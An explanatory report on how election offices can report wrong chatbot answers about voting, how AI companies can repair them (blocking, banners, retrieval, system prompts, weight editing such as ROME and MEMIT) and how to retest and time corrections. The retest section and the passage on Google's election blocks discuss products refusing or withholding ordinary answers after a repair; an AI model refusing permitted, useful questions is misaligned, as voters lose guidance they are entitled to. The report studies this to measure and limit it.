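FLARE-AI is still partly a plan. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released a working demo on 1 July. People could fill in the form, download a report and get a list of suggested recipients, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the system. Users had to send the file to any others themselves. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI makes people report more flaws or helps companies sort them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

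FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its 34 authors wanted legal and practical protections for outside researchers, a standard way to report flaws, and infrastructure for coordinating the response (Longpre and Appel, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, 2025). The proposal drew on an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where hundreds of people tested an AI model and an independent panel handled disputes over their reports. According to Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the team planned a prototype website for reports and hoped to pilot a "Disclosure Coordination Center". FLARE-AI appears to be that website, and it relies on existing bodies such as CERT/CC for coordination.

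Outside authorities were not the main audience for any of this. The experts came from AI companies, universities, security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations, and none came from an election office or medical society. The report fields that Longpre and colleagues list do not include a separate one for the official source of the correct answer, so it would have to go in the description or an attachment. For an election office, that source is the strongest part of the report.

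### How much detail to include

In the consultation, people who report errors wanted short forms, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. But the companies that receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team.

An AI system's name alone may not identify the version that made the error. Claude, for example, comes in several models and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through Anthropic's website, the developer interface and other firms' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, which matters partly because laws differ between places. Most of the surveyed reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text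 box.

An election office should lean towards detail because, unlike a volunteer who stumbles on a flaw, it has already tested the product and recorded most of this information. Many products don't show their exact version. If the office doesn't know it, it should write "unknown" and include a conversation link or ID, which may let the company look up the version in its records.

The office should report what it saw, for instance that every wrong answer cited the same old web page, rather than guess at the cause. Researchers in the consultation pointed out that outsiders often can't know the cause.

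The report should also say whether the error is already public. Recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only two of the surveyed forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, had a field for it. The office should put all its wordings into one report, because security researchers warned that many nearly identical reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

### A worked example

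Suppose that in September 2026 a Nevada election office finds a chatbot making the same kind of mistake as the models in the 2024 test, by telling people that registration closes on 6 October, four weeks before Election Day. A rushed official might write to the company: "Your chatbot is giving Nevada voters the wrong registration deadline. Please fix this urgently."

The table compares that message with a complete report. The test results are invented.

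| Field | Weak report | Complete report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | No name or office | Name, job title, office, government email address and phone number |
| Product and access route | "Your chatbot" | Public website, free version, new account, web search on |
| Model and version | Missing | Model name as shown on the page; version unknown |
| Time and place | Missing | 14 September 2026, 10:05 to 11:40 Pacific time, Reno, Nevada |
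| Questions | Missing | Three exact wordings, including "I just moved to Reno. Is there still time to register?" |
| Wrong answer | "The wrong registration deadline" | "The last day to register is October 6", with no mention of later options |
| Correct answer | Missing | 6 October is the deadline for registering by mail. Eligible voters can still register after that, including when they vote on 3 November |
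| Official source | Missing | Links to the state's registration page and the relevant section of state law, both checked on 14 September |
| Frequency | Missing | 18 of 30 answers, each from a new conversation. By wording: 3 of 10, 6 of 10 and 9 of 10 |
| Harm | "Urgently" | From 7 October, eligible voters who believe the answer will think they have missed their chance |
| Evidence | Missing | Links to two of the conversations, and the full text of all 30 answers with their citations |
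| Other reports | Missing | Copy sent to the model's developer the same day; not yet public |
| Request | "Please fix this" | Confirm receipt within three working days, and say before 7 October what has changed |

An employee who received the weak report would probably ask the chatbot for Nevada's deadline. If they used the wording that failed 3 times in 10, they would have a 70% chance of getting a correct answer on the first try and might close the case. The complete report points to the wording that failed 9 times in 10.

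The report needs to state the correct answer as carefully as the wrong one. If the office wrote only that the deadline was 3 November, the company might make the chatbot give that date to everyone, and the correction would then mislead people who planned to register by mail.

In the harm field, the reporter can explain why the company should act by a particular date, which the word "urgently" doesn't convey. In September the wrong answer does little damage, because it mostly encourages people to register early. From 7 October, it could lead eligible voters to believe they are too late to register.

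The office should put the product, the wrong answer, the right answer and the official source in the first few lines, since the person sorting reports may read no further. For ChatGPT, the office could click thumbs-down on one of the wrong answers and send the full report through Kodex as a Quick Question. For Copilot, it could use Microsoft's portal and include the conversation ID. Google's instructions for its AI summaries mention only a text box, so the office could publish the full report on its own website and paste the opening lines and a link into the box.

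## What a deployer can change to repair the answer

A company that receives a good error report still has to choose a repair. From fastest to slowest, it can withdraw the answer, put a banner beside it, change the sources the product retrieves, add a line to the system prompt, alter the model's weights, or train a new model. Most of the fast repairs hide or redirect a wrong answer without removing its cause. The slow ones do more to address the cause, but the fact may change again before they take effect.

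Suppose a state closes voter registration on Monday 5 October 2026. A storm shuts county offices in late September, and on the 28th a court extends the deadline to Friday 9 October. The state appeals. Chatbots still give the deadline as 5 October, and from the 6th that answer will lead eligible voters to think they are too late to register. Each repair would handle this case differently.

### Withdrawing the answer

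A company can stop its product from answering questions about a topic such as voting. A filter checks each question for the topic, and if it finds a match, the product shows a refusal or a list of links instead of a generated answer. If the company already runs such a filter, adding a topic probably takes only hours.

Voters can lose guidance when a deployer replaces written summaries with lists of links, as Google began doing for election searches on or around 2 February 2026. States United found that the summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the new responses had nine words of standard text and an average of 9.6 links. The share that mentioned a state's official election site fell from 55.6% to zero. That drop somewhat overstates the loss, because the lists still included an average of one or two links to state government sites. But voters had to pick those out from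 about eight others without any help.

Google may not have meant this as a repair. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the reply mentioned accuracy, fewer invented claims, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats the reply as the company's stated rationale, but it is weak evidence of Google's motives. The model probably had no information about such a recent product decision and would have generated a plausible reason anyway.

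The change was also uneven. Written summaries reappeared from 10 to 12 February and again on the 19th before disappearing. In spot checks on the same days, searches on other topics still produced summaries. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Google's default search still left out AI content on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, answered election questions. A voter who saw no summary in the default search could therefore still get a wrong answer from Gemini or AI Mode.

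The main side effect of a block is that it also removes good answers. At the error rate of autumn 2025, switching off all of Google's AI summaries would have removed about 13 accurate ones for every inaccurate one. Google has accepted a similar loss by withdrawing summaries for some health searches.

In the storm case, a block would stop the chatbot from giving 5 October as the deadline to anyone whose question the filter recognised. "When does registration close?" would probably trigger it, but "I just moved here, am I too late?" might not. Voters whose questions were blocked would get links instead, some to articles published before the ruling. A block makes most sense in the first hours after the court acts, when even the election office may not yet know how it will apply the order.

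### Adding a banner

A deployer can leave the answer in place and add a banner that links to a better source. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude's website shows a banner linking to TurboVote when users ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. Bernard notes that the sample banner also warns that Claude's information may be out of date. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

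A banner takes some work to build, but after that the company doesn't have to act when a fact changes. If Democracy Works updates its TurboVote entry on the day of the court's ruling, every voter who follows the link will see 9 October. The banner also keeps working when the format of the answers changes, because it sits outside the generated text. States United recommends banners to other companies for this reason.

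But the wrong answer stays on the screen. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on an October test of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Claude's rate was one in three, despite Anthropic's election measures. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have registered too late.

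Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web. Even if every one of those answers had carried a banner, voters who already had a clear answer would have had little reason to click the link. Those who did click would still have had to notice that the two dates disagreed and trust the right one.

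### Changing what the product retrieves

If the product searches the web before it answers, the company can change what the search returns. It can fetch the official page again, remove an outdated page from its index or rank official sites above others. Products could draw on official sites much more than they do. State and local governments supplied 41.5% of the links in States United's 2026 study, and Wikipedia supplied 12.3%. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia an average of between five and six times for each question about candidates for governor.

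In the storm case, the company would fetch the state's registration page as soon as it showed the new date, which might take from minutes to a few days. It would also have to deal with the many older pages that give 5 October, because adding the right page isn't enough if the wrong ones stay. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gave a small open model a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. The model answered only 59% of the questions correctly. Anand designed this as a stress test, and the strongest current models would probably do better, but a real search after a court ruling can easily return both dates.

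A correction to a search index reaches every product that uses the index, whichever model generates the answer, but it has no effect when the model doesn't search. Anthropic wrote more than 200 prompts about the US midterms, each in three versions, and measured how often they triggered a web search. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The three sample prompts that Anthropic published all asked who was running in 2026, which obviously calls for recent information. A question like "How long before an election do I have to register?" may trigger a search less often, because nothing in the question shows that the answer has just changed.

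Wording also affects whether a search finds the right page. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, turned about half a million changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions with answers. They stored these for five open models to look up. The models answered the stored questions almost perfectly. Accuracy fell to about 79% when the researchers reworded the questions, and to 66% when they rewrote them in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate.

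Questions that needed two stored facts barely improved, because the system found both only about 10% of the time. A voter who asks about "the county where the state university is" also needs two facts. Current chatbots often run several searches for one question, so this weakness is probably smaller now.

Retrieval is especially useful for a fact that may change again. If the appeal succeeds and the deadline goes back to 5 October, the state will edit its page, and the product can read the new version without another error report. The repair depends on that page being accurate and clear, though, and a state may mention the court order only in a press release while leaving the old date in the most prominent place on its website.

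### Changing the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a company can change it in minutes, though it would want to test the new version first. Claude's website and apps put one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply up-to-date information, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains. Anthropic updates this text periodically, but the updates don't apply to its developer interface, so a company that has built its own voting assistant on Claude would have to add the correction itself.

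After the storm, a company might add this line: "On 28 September a court moved this state's registration deadline from 5 to 9 October 2026." The model would receive it however the voter phrased the question and whether or not a search ran, so few methods would work better for correcting one urgent fact in one product.

This fix doesn't scale, however, because the line is part of every conversation, including those unrelated to elections. A 40-word note for each of the more than 10,000 election jurisdictions in the United States would add over 400,000 words to every chat. A note about one state could also affect answers about its neighbours, especially when the voter doesn't name a state.

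The worst failure would occur if a higher court restored the old deadline on 2 October and nobody deleted the line, which would then give the wrong date. This error would do more harm than the original one, because voters who waited until the 9th would miss the real deadline. A safer line would leave out the date and tell the model to fetch the state's registration page before answering any question about the deadline, an instruction that would still work after the appeal.

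Anthropic seems to have made a general version of this change. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of Claude's system prompts, records a new "search first" section from April 2026 for factual questions about the present-day world. Claude's errors in October suggest that such an instruction isn't enough by itself, though the section would not have applied to answers from the developer interface.

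### Editing a fact in the weights

All the repairs so far leave the model unchanged, so it will generate 5 October again whenever they fail. Changing the weights could correct the answer in every product that uses them, with or without a search, but only an organisation that controls the weights can do this. Microsoft can change which sources Copilot retrieves, but would need OpenAI's help to change what an OpenAI model has learned.

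Since about 2020, researchers have tried to change single facts in a model without retraining it, which they call knowledge editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), using models that are tiny by current standards. ROME is now mainly of historical interest, but many later methods build on the same idea.

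Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. Then they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. When they put the original states back one at a time, those in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the subject's name, did a lot to restore the correct answer, "Seattle". Most of that effect came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each word fragment separately.

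They therefore treated one matrix of weights in such a layer, *W*, as a lookup table. A subject such as the Space Needle produces a list of numbers called a key, *k*. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives a value, *Wk*, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. To change the fact, ROME first finds a new value, *v*, that makes the model produce the new answer. Then it changes the matrix so that the old key leads to the new value:

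*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

*C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Mathematicians call such a matrix "rank one", hence the method's name. Multiplying the new matrix by the key shows why the edit works:

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*.

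The same formula shows how an edit can damage other facts. For a different subject with key *q*, the value changes by *s*(*v* − *Wk*), where

*s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

For an unrelated subject, *s* should be close to zero. If it is 0.3, that subject's value moves by 30% of the full edit. An edit to one state's registration deadline could shift the answer for another state with a similar key. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) finds that these side effects are hard to catch because edits can affect seemingly unrelated facts.

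Researchers usually test an edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, gives it when the prompt is reworded, and still answers questions about other subjects as before. On thousands of invented facts, the editing method ROME succeeded 100% of the time on the original prompts and 96.4% on rewordings. The edited model was right about similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, also scored 100% on the original prompts, but the model was then right about similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

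Those scores can overstate how often the edited model gives the new answer, because an edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would have produced something else. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding models, not a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". Their follow-up method, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once.

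### How well edits hold up

Later tests that came closer to ordinary use were much less favourable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On average, the edited model then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, whereas earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%.

Much of the gap came from how earlier researchers had tested. They often fed the model the correct answer one fragment at a time, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. On one model, ROME's success rate was 95% with that cut and 48% when the model continued until it stopped by itself. One edited model produced the correct "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". After the storm, a voter could get "9 October" followed by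 something that contradicts it.

An edit can also tie the new answer to the subject regardless of what the sentence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods, including MEMIT. On one dataset, a model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary prompts, but still gave it 69% of the time when the researchers added "not". A model with this fault might complete "The deadline is no longer" with the new date, 9 October. On another of their four datasets, the model made this mistake only about 6% of the time.

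Asking for confirmation also caused trouble. When Liu and colleagues asked a second model whether the edited statements were true or false, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 93% to 37%, worse than guessing. Voters often ask for confirmation this way, as in "Is it true that I have until the 9th?"

A new deadline should also change the answers that depend on it. If registration closes on 9 October, that is 25 days before the election instead of 29, and a voter can still register on the 7th. The deadline for requesting a mail ballot should stay the same. Researchers call the changes in dependent answers ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with the musician Prince. If someone edits the model to give him a different sibling, the answer to "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" should also change, because Prince founded the label. The model's answer about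 who his mother is should stay the same.

Editing methods are bad at carrying a correction over to related questions. *SUIT* (2025) reports 100 single edits with each of three methods. The edited models got only 19% to 26% of the logically implied facts right, and none of the questions that, like the one about Paisley Park, referred to the edited subject by another name or role. A court order may be harder still, since it is an event with several consequences. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most methods that change the weights did poorly on facts about events, even with one edit.

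### What many edits do to a model

An AI company would have more than one deadline to correct. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits, and most of the remaining successes came from one form of fine-tuning. New edits had overwritten earlier ones. Thede and colleagues saw ROME and MEMIT break down within a few hundred updates. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers one explanation. It found that repeated edits gradually distort the main patterns in the weight matrices, which the model's general abilities depend on.

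Recent methods largely prevent the collapse that repeated edits can cause, at least on standard tests. *ALOE* (2026) reports success rates between 95.5% and 99.9% over up to 1,301 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes two methods that stayed stable over 20,000 edits because they rescale each update; without that step, performance collapsed. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports preserving a model's general abilities after 3,000 edits by changing only small, selected parts of it. But high scores on the original prompts are weak evidence that a model also handles negations and knock-on facts correctly.

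Editing a model can also make it worse at choosing between retrieved documents without changing its general knowledge score. After 1,000 edits with a gentle form of fine-tuning, the model in Anand's study scored exactly the same as before on a general knowledge test, but its accuracy at choosing between correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59% to 47%. With MEMIT, another editing method, it fell to 45%. The questions concerned facts that nobody had edited. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, while the edits themselves still scored 100%.

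That side effect is serious for election questions, because a company that corrected 1,000 old rules in the weights could make its model worse at choosing the right page after the next court ruling. Anand tested small models with deliberately confusing sets of documents, so the damage in a commercial chatbot might be much smaller. A company should still measure it before releasing an edited model.

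### Fine-tuning and retraining

A company that wants to change many facts in a model's weights may do better with ordinary fine-tuning than with a specialised editing method. Thede and colleagues added a small set of weights to a model and trained only those on each batch of updates. This fine-tuning matched or beat the editing methods over about the first 100,000 updates, then got worse as new facts displaced old ones. Blending the newly trained weights with the previous ones after each batch mostly prevented that loss. Retrieval still did much better than fine-tuning with or without blending, although it took up to twice as long to answer.

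Fine-tuning for the storm case would probably take days, plus the testing any new model version needs. The new version would then reach the company's own products and, in time, other firms that use its developer interface. Firms that stay on an older version would keep the error. If a higher court reversed the ruling, the company would have to train the model to give the old date again.

Retraining is slower still, because companies commonly take months to prepare a new model, and by then the election is over. The court's order applied only to one deadline in one year, but a model trained on October's news coverage might give 9 October, or "25 days before the election", as the state's normal rule in 2028. A developer would have to make sure the training data also included the fact that the extension was temporary.

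Retraining also doesn't guarantee that a new rule replaces an old one. Two years after Minnesota widened its rule on absentee-ballot witnesses, models still often gave the old rule. The companies had almost certainly trained new versions by then, but the old rule probably still appeared more often in the training data.

### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends mostly on how long the correct answer will stay correct. The table compares the storm deadline, which the appeal could change within days, with a standing misconception such as Minnesota's old witness rule.

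| Repair | Deadline that may move again | Standing misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the answer | Useful for a few hours, until officials explain the ruling | Poor, because voters lose an answer that the company could simply correct |
| Add a banner | Good, if the linked service is up to date | Some help, but the wrong rule stays in the answer |
| Change retrieved sources | Best main repair | Good whenever the product searches |
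| Change the system prompt | Good for an urgent case, preferably as an instruction to check the official page | Wasteful, because the line would have to stay indefinitely |
| Edit or fine-tune the weights | Avoid, because the new answer may soon be wrong | Worth doing for many corrections together, with tests for side effects |
| Retrain | Too slow | Best chance of a lasting fix, if the data clearly favour the new rule |

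After the storm ruling, a company could block answers to the question for the first few hours while it fetched the state's updated page and ranked outdated pages lower in the search results. It could then lift the block and keep an instruction in the system prompt that required a search, with a set review date. None of this would require changing the model's weights, and if the ruling were reversed on appeal, the company would need to update little besides its sources.

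For Minnesota's witness rule, a company could correct the sources immediately and then update the model's weights. It would need training examples that state the new rule in many wordings and languages and explain that the old one no longer applies. Some examples should include the question of whether a witness who isn't a registered voter is acceptable, because a voter would act on the answer. The company should keep the corrected sources in place even after the new model comes out, because the legislature could change the rule again.

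## Checking that the repair worked and timing it

When a company says it has fixed an error, the authority has to test the product again. The company may say so because the question in the error report now gets the right answer, but other wordings may still produce the wrong one, or the error may return with the next model. To say how long the correction took, the authority also has to decide which dates to compare.

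### Which dates to compare

Suppose the Arizona office reported the outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, and the case went as follows in 2026. The dates are invented.

| Event | Meaning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong answer | The earliest wrong answer that anyone saved | 3 March |
| Detection | The office notices the error | 1 September |
| Report | The office sends its error report | 14 September |
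| Acknowledgement | The company confirms receipt | 16 September |
| Stopgap | The company blocks the question | 18 September |
| Lasting fix | The chatbot gives the right deadline in every test | 19 October |
| Recurrence | The old deadline returns with a new model | 5 November |

The company could announce that it acted within four days of the report, and the office could complain that voters waited 230 days for a reliable answer. Both statements would be true, but neither figure shows that the office took 13 days to report the error after noticing it.

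Some of these dates are approximate. Arizona's temporary law dates from 2024, so the chatbot may have been wrong long before anyone saved an answer. Outsiders also see a change only when they test for it, so if an answer is wrong on Friday and right on Monday, the company could have changed it at any time in between. Asking a few questions every day would narrow the range of possible dates.

The date of a lasting fix is always provisional. The error recurred on 5 November, so the October repair didn't last, and by a strict definition the company still hasn't corrected the error. A safer wording for the office would be "correct in all tests from 19 October to 4 November".

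### What to ask again

The office should start by repeating its original questions, using the same product and settings and a new conversation each time. It should then try wordings the company has never seen, because a repair may work only for the wordings in the report. In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for two questions about liver tests, but searches such as "lft reference range" could still trigger one, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

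Average scores can hide this problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but individual answers often flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

Some of the new questions should be asked on someone else's behalf, such as "My father's ballot was flagged. How long does he have?" In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT's special health mode with 50 patient questions, and it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about another person's health. A repair made inside a special election mode could similarly miss relatives who ask for a voter.

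The office should also retest in other languages. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 55% of Spanish answers accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points lower in Spanish, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark each scored more than 20 points lower, so passing a retest in English is weaker evidence of a full repair for those three than for GPT-5.5.

Other products that use the same model need their own retests, as does the developer interface. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the public websites and the developer interfaces. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interfaces. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers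 turned off web search where they could, so the gap could be larger for election questions, which depend on web search.

A chatbot's answers through the developer interface and on the web can also diverge over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorsed pseudoscience. In November 2025, a version of Grok scored about 75 through the developer interface and 72 on the web. Within three months the web score had fallen almost to zero, while the developer interface score hadn't changed. Anyone who retested only through the developer interface would have missed the change.

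A new model version can get answers wrong that the old version got right, even if it is better on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results are relevant. In one setup, 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right became wrong after the move to Llama 3.1. It is also hard to predict which answers will become wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that worked across six benchmarks.

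The office should therefore retest after every announced update and also on a fixed schedule, since companies make many updates without announcing them, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, although the model name had not changed. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

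The retest also needs questions similar to the one whose answer was corrected. For Arizona, these might include how to fix a ballot with no signature, what the signature deadline is in Utah, and how to sign the envelope. A clumsy correction could lead the chatbot to give Arizona's deadline to Utah voters, and a broad block could stop it from explaining how to sign.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to spot needless refusals. Testers sort each response by type, such as an answer or a refusal, and compare two versions of the product on the same questions:

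*D* = number of questions whose response type changed / number of questions asked.

If 14 of 200 neighbouring questions got an answer before the repair and a refusal after it, and nothing else changed, *D* is 7%. The office would then read those 14 to see whether the refusals made sense. But *D* stays at zero if the only change is that an answer gives a different date, so the office still has to grade the answers for accuracy.

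### How many clean answers the retest needs

Suppose the office wants to be 95% confident that the chatbot now gives the old deadline less than 1% of the time. The 3/*n* rule suggests about 300 clean answers, and the exact calculation gives nearly the same number:

0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The office would need 299 answers, all correct, to support the 1% limit. If it planned the test to allow one error, it would need 473.

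Asking a question 299 times in the same wording doesn't give 299 independent answers. In the invented Arizona test, ten runs of each wording produced no errors for the direct question, three for the general question and nine for the worried voter's question. An office that asked only the direct question 299 times could have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to fix.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for tests of language models:

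design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1).

Here *m* is the number of times the office runs each wording. The correlation ρ is 0 if the wording makes no difference, and 1 if each wording always gets the same result. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent answers they are worth. The standard estimate of ρ from those Arizona results is about 0.64, which gives these values for 300 clean answers:

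| How the office gets 300 clean answers | Independent answers they are worth | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 300 times | 1.6 | 85% |
| 10 wordings, 30 times each | 15 | 18% |
| 100 wordings, 3 times each | 132 | 2% |
| 300 wordings, once each | 300 | 1% |

These figures are rough, because three wordings are far too few to estimate ρ precisely, and the repair may have changed it. The office can't estimate ρ from the retest either if every answer is right. The 85% in the top row applies to voters' questions in general. Three hundred correct answers to one repeated wording would still be good evidence about that wording.

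Translating the questions doesn't solve the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats translations of one question as a cluster, and a cluster whose answers always agree counts as only one observation.

Few county offices will write 300 different questions, but 59 different wordings are enough to rule out an error rate above 5% if the system answers all of them correctly. A 5% limit is a realistic target for a small office and a large improvement on 40%.

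### How many wrong answers a delay produces

The damage from a slow correction depends on how many people ask in the meantime. A simple estimate is

wrong answers = questions per day × error rate × days uncorrected.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot gets 20 questions a day about mismatched signatures in Arizona and gives the old deadline 40% of the time. It would give about 1,600 wrong answers in the 199 days between 3 March and the stopgap on 18 September.

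After Election Day, voters start hearing that their signatures don't match, and the number of questions might rise to 2,000 a day. If the error returned at the same rate on Thursday 5 November, the chatbot would give 3,200 wrong answers by the end of Sunday the 8th, twice as many as in the previous 199 days. The estimate should therefore use each day's expected number of questions, not a yearly average.

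Only the company knows how many people ask. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, so the total could be large even for an obscure rule. Far fewer votes would be lost than wrong answers given, because many people who ask have no problem with their own ballot, and others would fix the problem straight away or check with the county.

Suppose the company corrects the returned error on Monday 9 November. That takes four days, which is fast by most standards, but the real deadline was Sunday. A voter who asked on Friday, read that Tuesday was the last day and planned to call the county on Monday has already lost the vote.

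A correction late on Friday would have prevented the weekend's 1,600 wrong answers, but it wouldn't have reached people who had already asked and had no reason to ask again. The same four-day delay in July would have produced about 32 wrong answers, with months left to correct them. An authority should therefore state how long before the deadline a correction arrived, as well as how many days it took.

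### How quickly companies respond

There seems to be no systematic public data on how quickly AI companies correct factual errors that outsiders report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public, so outsiders can't compile the data themselves.

Software security shows what data on repair times could look like. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports software flaws to the companies that make the software, records the date of each report and publishes an advisory once the company has released a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the time between report and advisory to measure how fast companies make repairs. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, gives a median of 44 days for outside reports about Google's Chrome browser in 2025.

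The closest thing to a measured test for chatbots comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and concerns harmful content. CCDH set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Ireland, and on 17 September 2025 it used OpenAI's web form to report 20 ChatGPT responses about self-harm and eating disorders. Two weeks later it had received one reply, sent after seven days, that didn't identify the report it was about (CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). That is a poor result for such serious material, but the reports all came from one account, and CCDH measured replies, not whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI might also give a government office's reports more attention than a teenager's.

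OpenAI's own figures for requests from people correcting their personal data look much better. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 of these requests worldwide in 2024, with an average response time under 72 hours. The figures don't cover wrong answers on voting.

EU law also requires OpenAI to publish how long it takes to act on notices about illegal content or breaches of its terms. An answer that gives a wrong deadline will often be neither, so these figures will often not cover it. The medians can also mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 200 hours, the category would show 2 hours even if nearly all the notices were in the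 slowest one.

### Why the known cases mislead

Without systematic data, most of the evidence comes from cases that journalists have covered. Corrections in those cases are probably faster than in others, since press attention can prompt a company to act, as it apparently did with The Washington Post's review of voter guides. An error that a county clerk reports with a thumbs-down button brings no such pressure, and if nobody fixes it, it probably never becomes publicly known.

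Unresolved errors also distort the average, because they have no end date and so are left out of it. Suppose an authority reports ten errors and follows each for 100 days. The company corrects four of them, after 2, 4, 9 and 20 days, and leaves the other six. The average for the corrected errors is about nine days, but the median for all ten is more than 100 days. The same problem arises in software, where *SoK* found that most flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed.

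There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because a company may correct an error the day an official emails a contact there, and neither side has much reason to publicise it. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it would have to be very common to offset all the reports that go unanswered.

An authority can avoid most of this bias in its own records by logging every error on the day of the report and keeping unanswered reports in the count. It can then give the share of errors corrected within 7, 30 and 90 days. In the invented example, those shares would be 20%, 40% and 40%.

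## How long documented corrections took in elections, health and news

Documented corrections of AI products have taken from ten days to most of two years. Most withdrew the wrong answer or added a link but did not supply the right answer. The measured time also depends heavily on the starting date. Google removed one misleading health summary nine days after a newspaper wrote about it, but roughly six months after health charities showed it to the company.

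### Grok and the ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the assistant on X, which listed nine states where "the ballot deadline has passed", including Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. The answer was referring to the deadline for naming candidates, which implied that the Democrats could no longer replace Biden on those ballots, but they still could in all nine states.

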